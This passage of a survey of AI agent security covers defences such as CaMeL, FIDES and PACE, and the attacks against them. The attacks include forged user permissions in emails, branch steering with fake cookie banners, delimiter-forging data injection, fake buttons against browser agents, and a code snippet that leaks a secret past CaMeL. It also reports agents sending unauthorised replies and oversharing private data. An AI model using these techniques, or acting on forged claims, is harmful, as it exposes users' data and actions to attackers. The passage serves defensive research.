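emails  = read_emails(today)
address = ask_quarantined("Find Anna's address", emails, type = EmailAddress)
figures = read_file("/shared/q3-figures.pdf")
send_email(to = address, attachment = figures)
```

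An attacker has sent an email claiming that Anna now uses anna@outside.example, and the quarantined model returns that address. The control flow is unchanged and the answer has the right type, so with the dual-model pattern alone, the figures would go to the attacker.

CaMeL can stop this because its interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. One tag records the value's sources and another records who may read it. Here the address came from an incoming email, and only the company's staff may read the figures. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool call, its arguments and their tags. A sensible policy for email would require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source or to belong to someone who may read the attachment. The outside address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the call. The policy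 would allow Anna's real company address, but also the address of a colleague whose account the attacker had taken over.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, which can waste a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. An agent might analyse an alert for a long time before the interpreter blocked the final step because the plan had no step for requesting approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a map of every path it could take and checks the rules against that map before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes it to the planner, which can try to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

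### Labels that combine as data mix

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. It puts a label with two parts on every piece of data. Integrity is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive value of each part. The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for this combination:

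T ⊔ U = U  and  L ⊔ H = H

Suppose the office assistant writes a note using the company's salary file, which is trusted and secret, and a public web page, which is untrusted and public:

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

Mixing data can never make a label less restrictive, so the note is labelled both untrusted, because the web page may have influenced it, and secret, because it may contain salaries.

A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join of two such labels keeps only the people on both lists. If Anna, Boris and Chen may read one document, and Boris, Chen and Dana may read another, only Boris and Chen may read a summary of both.

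FIDES uses the labels in two basic rules. A consequential call may run only if trusted data alone led to it, and a call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Designers can apply either rule or both, depending on the tool. The recipient rule doesn't by itself prevent hijacking, but it limits what the attacker can get.

As soon as the planner reads one untrusted email, the untrusted label spreads to everything it does afterwards, and the rules block most useful actions. FIDES therefore hides data in a named variable whenever reading the data would make the planner's label more restrictive. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but the rules then block certain calls.

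Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to read the latest three emails and, if one contains a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The planner fetches the emails as hidden variables and has the quarantined model check whether any of them contains a request. Constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model can produce, restricts the answer to true or false. The planner reads the answer and, if it is true, has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

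Untrusted data has now influenced the planner, but only by one bit, which is hard to fit an instruction into. FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a true-or-false answer where it would reject free text. Anyone who can send email, including the attacker, can still cause a false appointment by asking for a meeting.

### What isolation costs

With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it is meant to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) give a lower completion rate of 67%, possibly from an earlier version of the results. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They propose allowing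 read-only actions after a basic check and keeping the strictest checks for actions such as sending email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. Without those checks, CaMeL protects control flow but would let the quarterly figures go to the false Anna.

Costa and colleagues measured a similar effect with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with no attack present. The last column is the share of tasks in which the agent must look at the data to decide what to do next.

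| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules | Tasks whose steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding data in variables recovers some of the performance lost to the rules, except in the travel environment, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, also predicts that the performance loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

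By the researchers' count, one of AgentDojo's standard attacks hijacked the ordinary agent 152 times and never hijacked FIDES. The benchmark itself counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified them after reading the logs. Some of the cases they reclassified across the different agents were actions that the policy allowed, such as posting a Slack message without a link, so the finding of zero hijackings depends partly on accepting the policy's definition of harm. Without the label rules, FIDES let through 21 attacks, because nothing stopped the planner from reading a variable and following instructions in it.

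In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to isolation. An ordinary agent in a real office would have to ask the user before every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule. They therefore measured how many tasks each agent finished without asking anyone. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia builds on FIDES but tells the planner what the rules are, so it can avoid breaking them. This is a good argument for companies that already require approvals, but it won't persuade a user who would otherwise have let the agent run unsupervised.

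### When the steps themselves arrive in an email

If the user tells the assistant to do whatever Anna's email asks, a plan made in advance has the same problem as Progent's first policy, because the steps are in an email that no one has read yet. CaMeL's planner never sees the email. FIDES's planner can open it, but then needs approval to act on it. This explains many of the failures in the banking environment, where tasks often tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

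The quarantined model can choose from a fixed list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message, and the planner can act on the choice. This only works for requests that the designer or planner thought of in advance.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can read it once and mark it as trusted, and the assistant can then do all ten without asking for approval ten times. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals or endorsements across its completed tasks, compared with 37 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

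Endorsement makes the user's one decision much more important, because the assistant will also trust any instruction in the email that the user overlooks or can't see. Kolluri and colleagues leave it to later work to design a prompt that would help users notice such instructions.

### PACE: checking the request just before each call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) instead lets the model read untrusted text and choose its next step. It then checks each tool call immediately before execution to try to ensure that the user authorised the action.

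PACE makes two checks on a tool call. The provenance check traces where the values in the call came from, using a record of everything the agent has read and done. If untrusted or private data can reach a harmful effect through the call, this check flags the call for blocking. The permission check compares the call's concrete effects with permissions that software derives from the user's authenticated request. Each permission has limits, such as a purpose, a resource and an expiry time, and nothing the model writes can expand it. PACE can allow a call that the provenance check would block if the permission check accepts it.

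Li and colleagues also reran older defences on newer models. These are their results with gpt-5.6-luna, with attack figures for the most successful type of attack. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
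| None | 100.0% | 73.8% | 19.5% | 74.8% |
| CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% | 0.0% | 73.6% |

CaMeL was safe on AgentDyn because it did nothing. On AgentDojo, 36.1% of attacks against it succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with its design. The attacks may have fallen outside CaMeL's threat model, or the researchers may have set up its policies differently from how its developers did. Their FIDES results raise the same doubt. On the web-browsing benchmark WASP, attacks succeeded more often against FIDES than against an undefended agent, whereas Kolluri and colleagues reported no successful attacks there against Prudentia, which uses the same enforcement. CaMeL's completion rate was lower than the 77% it reached with the older o3, so a newer model doesn't automatically help an isolated agent complete more tasks.

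When the researchers switched parts of PACE on and off, the permission check provided most of the security. Tracing values without the permission check cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%, because nearly everything an email-reading assistant does depends on untrusted data. The tested version can restore blocked calls, whereas the formal guarantees apply to a stricter version.

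PACE was tested against an adaptive attack, which is unusual for this kind of defence. A search program tried to make the agent do 30 things that the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11.4%. The search was small, at 50 runs per case, and it didn't include attacks that stay within what the user had authorised, such as changing the text of an email the user wanted sent.

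### Agents that operate a screen, and branch steering

Isolation seems hardest for an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It normally looks before every action, so any text on the screen reaches the planner. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write a program that covers everything it expects might appear. A quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined call answers a question such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

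The system retained up to 57% of the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from 2025, on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. With five attempts at each task, it solved 62 of the 109 tasks that the model had solved without isolation. It solved 28.4% on the first attempt. The five-attempt figure is realistic only if something can tell which attempt worked. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version built on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

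An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can mislead the agent about what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A careful plan for almost any website will include a branch that closes the cookie banner if there is one. The researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The vision model reported a banner, the interpreter followed the approved branch, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. They also altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model returned the advertisement's position when the plan needed the position of something else.

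One defence compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It caught the fake banner in simple advertisements but not in ones that attackers could program. The other defence used a second vision model to check the first model's answer. It could not reliably tell fake cookie banners from real ones without also rejecting many legitimate pages, and the altered pixels got past it even at its strictest setting.

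CaMeL's policies don't help much here. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but a click on the screen might close a banner or confirm a bank transfer, and you can't tell which from the coordinates. An assistant with ordinary email and calendar tools is easier to protect because its tools have clear meanings. But its plans also have branches, and an attacker can trigger the one for urgent requests by writing an email that sounds urgent.

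The damage an attacker can do depends on which branches the plan contains. A branch for closing a cookie banner is so common that an attacker can count on it. To trigger a fund transfer, an attacker would need a plan that already includes one and would have to feed the agent several false observations in the right order. People can also inspect the plan before it runs, which they can't do with an agent that decides as it goes.

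### Side channels

Even when every labelled value goes only where the rules allow, an outsider may learn a secret from what the agent does. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, so whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits. Errors and delays can also reveal information.

CaMeL tries to track some of these indirect flows, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. A version of their example shows it:

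```
unsure = True
rich = True
if balance > 100000: unsure = False
if unsure: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "hello")
```

If the balance is above 100,000, the third line changes "unsure" to False, and CaMeL marks "unsure" as secret because the change depended on the balance. The fourth line then does nothing, so "rich" keeps its public label. The last line depends only on a public value, so CaMeL allows the email, and the outsider who receives it learns that the balance is high. With a lower balance, "rich" becomes False and no email goes out.

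This leaks one bit, and only if the trusted planner writes code like this, because the attacker can't write the program. The second gap that Garby and colleagues found makes small leaks more serious. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a loop that retries after a failure, and nothing tracks what that loop reveals. An attacker who could see whether the policy blocked each attempt, and could trigger more attempts, could recover a whole secret one bit at a time.

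Costa and colleagues chose not to make FIDES block indirect flows. They note that an observer who sees the order of the agent's tool calls may be able to infer something from it, but that preventing this would forbid almost every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything secret.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation carries labels forward. They had a computer check the proof that secrets can't influence public results, though whether a program finishes can still leak information. An agent written in the language completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. So an agent with sound tracking doesn't have to complete fewer tasks than one with CaMeL's tracking, at least in banking.

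### Who decides what is trusted?

All of these systems need someone to decide which data to trust before tracking begins, and no proof can correct a wrong decision. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the least specified part of the design. They note the risk of pasted text in the user's own request, and report that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data that a developer forgets to label. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

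Designers have to decide separately whether to trust each field of an email or calendar entry. Mail servers can often authenticate the sender's address, so a designer might reasonably trust that field and distrust the subject and body. A calendar entry may have a reliable creation time but a description that any outsider could have written. Labelling the whole entry as untrusted may prevent the assistant from using the time, while labelling it as trusted lets the planner read an attacker's description.

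The published tests mostly avoid the problem of deciding which data to label as untrusted. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant they knew in advance where every attack would be. A company labelling its own mailboxes, calendars and shared drives would not know this.

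## Which attacks remain when instructions and data are kept apart?

An attacker can mislead the office assistant without giving it an order. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, which includes an email from the attacker about the refund for a cancelled trip. The attacker mentions in passing that the user has already told the travel desk the assistant will confirm the bank details. The assistant may then send the details, because it takes this claim as evidence that the user wants it to.

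Training a model to ignore instructions inside data doesn't stop an attack that contains false information but no instructions. A planner isolated from the data wouldn't send an email if the user had asked only for a summary, but its plan will include a reply if the user has asked the assistant to deal with travel refunds. The attacker then only needs to get the assistant to act on false information, as in branch steering.

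### Contextual integrity and the travel refund

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) analyses these attacks using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) applied to public surveillance. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which it occurs. For example, a patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about an illness, but has good reason to object if the doctor then tells the patient's employer.

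A complete norm specifies five parameters. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists them as the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass. Consent is the most familiar transmission principle, but a flow can also depend on confidentiality, a legal duty or a judge's warrant. An attacker could misrepresent any of the five in the travel-refund email:

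| Parameter | Genuine refund | What an attacker could misrepresent |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, who has told the assistant to reply | The attacker forges a message in which the user tells the assistant to reply |
| Receiver | The company's travel desk | The reply address belongs to the attacker |
| Subject | The user | The attacker also asks for the details of a colleague who was on the trip |
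| Information type | An account number for the refund | The attacker describes a login code as a refund reference |
| Transmission principle | The user has approved the refund | The attacker invents the approval |

Nissenbaum provisionally treats an information flow that breaks an established norm as a violation, then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting before deciding whether it is justified. An agent that reasons this way can go wrong at either stage. It may misread the flow by believing an invented approval. Or it may read the flow correctly but misjudge it because a persuasive email describes a client who will suffer unless somebody replies.

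Nissenbaum has also become more open to a sixth parameter, which covers what the receiver may use the information for. This might matter in the refund example, because someone who collects an account number to pay a refund could use it to take a payment instead.

### Emails that differ in one clause

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested existing defences on pairs of nearly identical business emails. One email in each pair contains a false claim of permission, for example that the finance department has cleared the assistant to send expense confirmations. The other replaces that claim with a harmless invitation to reply. Both mention the assistant, their lengths differ by at most 15 words, and the researchers banned the usual signs of an injection, such as commands addressed to the model.

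The user's request also differs. With the false email, the user asks only for a summary, so the assistant should send nothing. With the harmless one, the user has asked the assistant to handle such emails, so it should reply.

The researchers ran Meta's classifier, Prompt Guard, on the emails and measured its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of attacks a filter catches against the share of harmless emails it flags, as the threshold moves. The area under it equals a probability:

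AUROC = P(a random attack scores higher than a random harmless email)

Suppose a filter gives two attacks scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two harmless emails scores of 0.4 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of an attack with a harmless email, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. A perfect filter would get 1, and a filter that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5.

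Prompt Guard scored between 0.43 and 0.59. Changing the threshold can't fix a filter with scores this low, because a setting that caught 95% of the attacks would also flag roughly 95% of the harmless emails.

SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions, did worse than no defence. The trained model sent unauthorised replies in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the model it was based on. The training gives a model no reason to doubt a claim that isn't phrased as an instruction, which would explain why it didn't help, but it's less clear why it made the results worse.

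These results count against filters and this kind of training, but not against every defence. The user's request alone is enough to tell most of the pairs apart. A rule that let the assistant send mail only when the user had asked for it would stop the attacks, whatever the email claimed. Such a rule is hard to apply because people ask indirectly. "Handle my meeting confirmations" permits some replies and not others, and software has to work out which.

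### An attacker who adjusts the claim

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then built an adaptive attack on an email agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same model as the attacker. The attacker wrote an email containing a claim of permission, a judge assessed whether the agent had mistaken that claim for the user's own words, and the attacker revised the email. They ran the attack three independent times on each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 emails per run. In every scenario, the user's request gave no permission to send anything.

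The agent replied in 145 scenarios (96.7%). The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the fixed emails from the earlier test.

The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. In one scenario, the user had asked for a summary of messages about staff training. The agent warned the user and sent nothing when an outsider merely claimed that it had permission to confirm attendance. But when the attacker put the permission in a forged message from the user, the agent attributed it to the user and offered to reply. A vaguer forgery was less effective because the agent noticed that a formal audit record went beyond routine messages. The attacker then narrowed the forged permission to training confirmations, and the agent sent the reply.

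The successful emails also worked on other models without further changes:

| Model | Fixed emails | Emails written to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

Attacks that rely on strings of odd tokens often fail on models other than the one they were developed against. A plausible forged email seems more likely to work across models, perhaps because any capable model can understand the email's false story.

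The 96.7% figure calls for caution because the test removed one of the main protections by instructing the agent to send mail directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. Nothing outside the model checked its tool calls. The replies in the published examples were also routine, such as confirming attendance at a course. An agent that sends such replies too readily might still refuse to mail out the contact list.

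In a second version, the attacker had to persuade the agent without inventing any permission, for example by saying that other departments had already replied or that silence would harm the user. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2. The researchers treat that figure as exploratory because the attacking model sometimes invented permission anyway.

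### Permission that stretches too far

Agents also misjudge permission when nobody is trying to deceive them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets an agent carry out one kind of request from a particular person, who then asks for something else. With no earlier requests as context, the three models they tested carried out 30% to 36% of these out-of-scope requests. After one to ten ordinary requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

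The agent seems to learn what the user meant from the interaction history, but an attacker could corrupt that history by starting with harmless requests and patiently shaping the agent's idea of what is normal.

In another 100 scenarios, a colleague asks the assistant in one email thread to update an internal record, which the user has allowed, and to write to an outsider, which the user hasn't. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added one sentence saying that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero. A policy on tool calls could remove the remaining 12%.

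### Why some mistakes may be unavoidable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. Their May version made the argument informally, and a revision in November added a proof. With the travel refund, it runs as follows:

1. Sometimes the user really has approved the refund, and the assistant should confirm it.
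2. An attacker can write an email that makes the same claims when the user has approved nothing.
3. If the assistant has exactly the same information in both situations, it must treat them alike. Let p be the probability that it sends the confirmation.
4. In the false case, it wrongly sends the confirmation with probability p. In the genuine case, it wrongly withholds it with probability 1 − p.
5. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. An assistant that always makes the same choice is certain to be wrong in one of the two situations.

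Persuasion creates the same problem even if the assistant identifies all five parameters correctly. An email may say that an important client has been waiting since Monday. A quick reply serves the user if that's true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely to manipulate the assistant.

The proof is sound, but it depends almost entirely on its third step, which assumes that the genuine and false situations look identical to the assistant after every check it can make. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. They expect the trade-off to persist for a fully autonomous agent because attackers can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them.

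The result also gives the two mistakes equal weight, which designers needn't do. Failing to confirm a refund wastes a few minutes of the user's time, while sending bank details to a stranger may do much more harm. An assistant that never sends bank details on the basis of an email will refuse every legitimate request of that kind in order to avoid obeying a malicious one, and for that action it's probably the right choice.

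### Checking a claim through another channel

An assistant that can search the user's sent mail could easily have checked the forged quotation in the adaptive attack. Ordinary software could do the search, so the check wouldn't rely on the model's judgement. A missing message wouldn't prove forgery, since the user might have deleted it, but it would be a good reason to ask the user.

After confirming who sent an email, an assistant still has to check that the sender's claims are supported and that the proposed action is permitted. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) calls these three checks authentication, verification and authorisation. The travel desk's email may be authentic even though the clerk who wrote it has confused two employees. Even if the refund is real, the user may not have allowed the assistant to send account numbers.

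*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) applies this to cooperating agents, one of which might falsely report that someone has approved a document for release. Other agents may then repeat the claim in good faith, so hearing it from several agents adds little evidence. The paper's system, ASE-EC, keeps records of tasks and permissions that don't depend on what the agents say. Similarly, a company could have its office assistant take approvals from the expenses system and never from email.

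This partly answers the point about endless contexts. If only certain records can grant permission, designers don't have to verify every story an attacker might tell. The assistant can read any number of invented approvals without being able to act on them. It will miss some genuine permissions, such as one the user gave a colleague over lunch, and will have to ask about those, though too many questions would bring back approval fatigue.

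Claims about facts are harder to deal with than claims about permission. There may be no record of whether a client is really waiting, and any record that does exist may be wrong if an attacker can write to it.

### The Defense Trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, April 2026) gives a different impossibility result, for defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. The paper treats the possible prompts as points in a space X and gives each prompt x a score f(x) for how harmful the model's behaviour would be. Prompts that score below a threshold τ are safe, and those above it are unsafe. A defence is a function D that takes a prompt and returns a prompt.

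The theorem assumes that X is connected, meaning in one piece, and Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. It also assumes that f is continuous, so that small changes to a prompt make small changes to its score, and that X contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Under these assumptions, no D can have all three of the following properties:

- D is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
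- D(x) = x for every safe prompt, so legitimate users notice no difference.
- f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt, so the result is always safe.

To see why, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own harm score, and the threshold is 0.5. The defence must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it's continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not below the threshold.

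The result so far guarantees only a prompt exactly on the boundary, which may be harmless. A stronger theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the harm score rises fast enough beyond the boundary, compared with how quickly the defence can lower it. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer.

The theorem's assumptions exclude most defences that matter for an AI agent. A filter that blocks every email scoring above 0.9 isn't continuous, because a tiny change in the score can decide whether the email gets through. In the example with numbers, a discontinuous defence could turn everything from 0.5 upwards into 0, which would keep the safe prompts unchanged and make all the others safe. Bhatt and colleagues also list training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters, combinations of defences and human review as outside the theorem. Isolated planners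 and policies on tool calls fall outside it too, since they don't work by rewriting the prompt.

Real prompts are made of separate tokens, so continuity may not be the right assumption. The researchers therefore prove a version for finite sets of prompts. In this version, any defence that makes every prompt safe and leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, since a filter that replaces every attack with a blank page does the same. The company should still log the attack before the filter erases it.

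Their experiments support the narrow reading. On a grid of 82 prompt types for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 were unsafe. A discontinuous defence that could move each prompt up to eight steps across the grid left none unsafe. A smooth defence left 68 unsafe, but the researchers had built it to move prompts mostly sideways and only slightly towards safety. The prompts were also direct requests for forbidden content, so the results have little bearing on planted emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument identifies a more serious limit for agents, because it doesn't depend on continuity and applies to any defence without the missing evidence.

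### Forged structure inside the data

A forged quotation is a false statement in ordinary prose. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack from July that forges the records around the prose. The office assistant's email tool returns text with labelled fields, including a sender field that the mail service fills in and a body that an outsider writes.

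Delimiters are symbols, such as quotation marks and braces, that show where each field ends. In an agent data injection, the attacker writes symbols in the body of an email that look like the end of that email and the start of another, with Alice's address in the second sender field. The mail software still has one email from the attacker, but the model interprets it as two, one of them from Alice.

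Choi and colleagues define the attack by its effect on the model. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U:

```
instruction injection:  model(I, T, U + A)  behaves like  model(I + A, T, U)
agent data injection:   model(I, T, U + A)  behaves like  model(I, T + A, U)
```

In the second case, the agent keeps working on the user's task but uses facts the attacker has chosen. If the user says "follow the instructions in Alice's latest email" and the attacker wrote those instructions, the agent obeys the user by following them.

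Programmers usually stop this sort of forgery by escaping, which marks the symbols in the body so that a parser treats them as plain text. But a language model often reads the escaped symbols as real ones, and the forgery can work without the right symbols. With GPT-5.2, escaped quotation marks worked in 41.8% of tests and dollar signs in 38.8%. This weakens protection like that of StruQ's front end, because software can delete exact reserved markers but not everything that resembles them.

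The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases, using simple questions such as who wrote the first comment. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on descriptions of web pages. On JSON, attacks with a complete fake record worked much better than those with a few stray fields, which succeeded in at most 20.0% of cases.

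### Why confirmation prompts did little

Choi and colleagues also attacked real products. On a shopping page, they planted a review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same ID number as the real "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open agent called Nanobrowser all numbered page elements in order, so an attacker could predict the number. An agent trying to read more reviews would click "Buy Now" instead.

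Claude in Chrome asked the user before clicking an element, but didn't say which element or why, so the user couldn't tell a purchase from an ordinary click.

The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI gave more explanation, but that didn't help either. In one attack, the user had asked for a maintainer's fix for a bug in a software project. An outsider's comment on the project contained a second, fake comment from a maintainer, recommending a command that supposedly fixed the bug. In another attack, a proposed code change included a fake record showing that the agent had already inspected the code and found it harmless. Each agent showed its reasoning when it asked for approval, but that reasoning started from the forged fact and sounded sensible. A user could have caught the forgery by checking the project's website, but that would have meant doing the work the agent was supposed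 to save.

The office assistant's approval request would be better if its facts came from the software rather than from the model. If the request shows the sender's address as the mail server recorded it, the user sees the attacker's address even when the model misidentifies the sender as Alice.

### Defences against forged records

To compare defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 of their attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2:

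| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Why attacks got through or failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | The model often accepted the forged fields |
| Prompt Guard 2 (input filter) | 50.0% | It detected none of the 108 attacks |
| AlignmentCheck (output filter) | 45.4% | The agent's actions still fitted the user's request |
| IsolateGPT (plan-then-execute) | 40.7% | The plan didn't change, only the values in it |
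| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | Attackers could still add false items to a list |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | The forgery fooled the quarantined model |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% | A programming error lost some of the labels |
| Progent | 22.2% | Some policies didn't restrict the forged value |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | The labels followed the untrusted data everywhere |

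AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the attacks to a person but gave the right reason for only one, so its warnings could have misled the reviewer. The error in CaMeL may also have contributed to its surprisingly poor result in the tests of PACE, if those tests used the same code.

AgentDojo's ordinary injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases against the same defences. The comparison with forged-record attacks is somewhat unfair, because developers have trained models to resist injected instructions but not forged records. Neither set of attacks was tailored to the defence it faced, so both success rates may be too low.

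Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Random tags seem to be a better compromise. Software adds an unpredictable code to each genuine field name, and the model is instructed to trust only fields with that code. With this defence, the agent completed 83.3% of its tasks. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers. But if the attacker guessed the right identifier, attacks on web pages succeeded at least 60% of the time. The tags also can't protect text without named fields, and they helped little when the agent had to add up a list that contained a false payment.

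Deleting every symbol that might serve as a delimiter also reduced the attacks, but it damaged ordinary links and file paths. Even without an attack, the models' accuracy on JSON fell from more than 81% to about 70%.

Choi and colleagues suggest training models to separate trusted from untrusted data, and training filters to recognise forged structure. For many tasks, ordinary software could avoid the problem by selecting emails from Alice's real address before the model reads anything. The mail service already records who sent each message, so exposing this kind of falsehood doesn't require new evidence, as checking a claim about a waiting client would.

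The Hacker News reported in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack. Choi told the site that the researchers knew of no released or planned fix. There were no public reports of anyone using the attack outside research.

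## How can an agent do its work without seeing or sharing more personal data than it needs?

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Boris, and the calendar shows that the user has chemotherapy at that time. Boris needs to know the new time but not the reason. If the assistant writes "I have chemotherapy on Thursday, could we meet on Friday?", it leaks medical information even though there is no attacker. Most defences against prompt injection would let this email through, because it goes to the right person and does what the user asked.

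An attacker may trick an agent into sending out personal data, or the agent may overshare, passing on more than the task requires without being attacked. Data minimisation, which limits what the agent collects and passes on to what the task needs, helps with both problems because an agent can't reveal information it never received.

### How often agents overshare

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks using working copies of a forum, a shop and the software site GitLab. Each task came with an invented conversation or document that mixed facts the agent needed with private facts it didn't need. In one task, the agent had to comment on a code change after reading a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The agent correctly approved the change but mentioned the absence in its public comment. GPT-4o judged whether each action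 revealed any of the irrelevant private facts.

The researchers then added instructions explaining which kinds of data are sensitive, with worked examples:

| Agent's model | Tasks with a leak | With privacy instructions | Tasks completed | With privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
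| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
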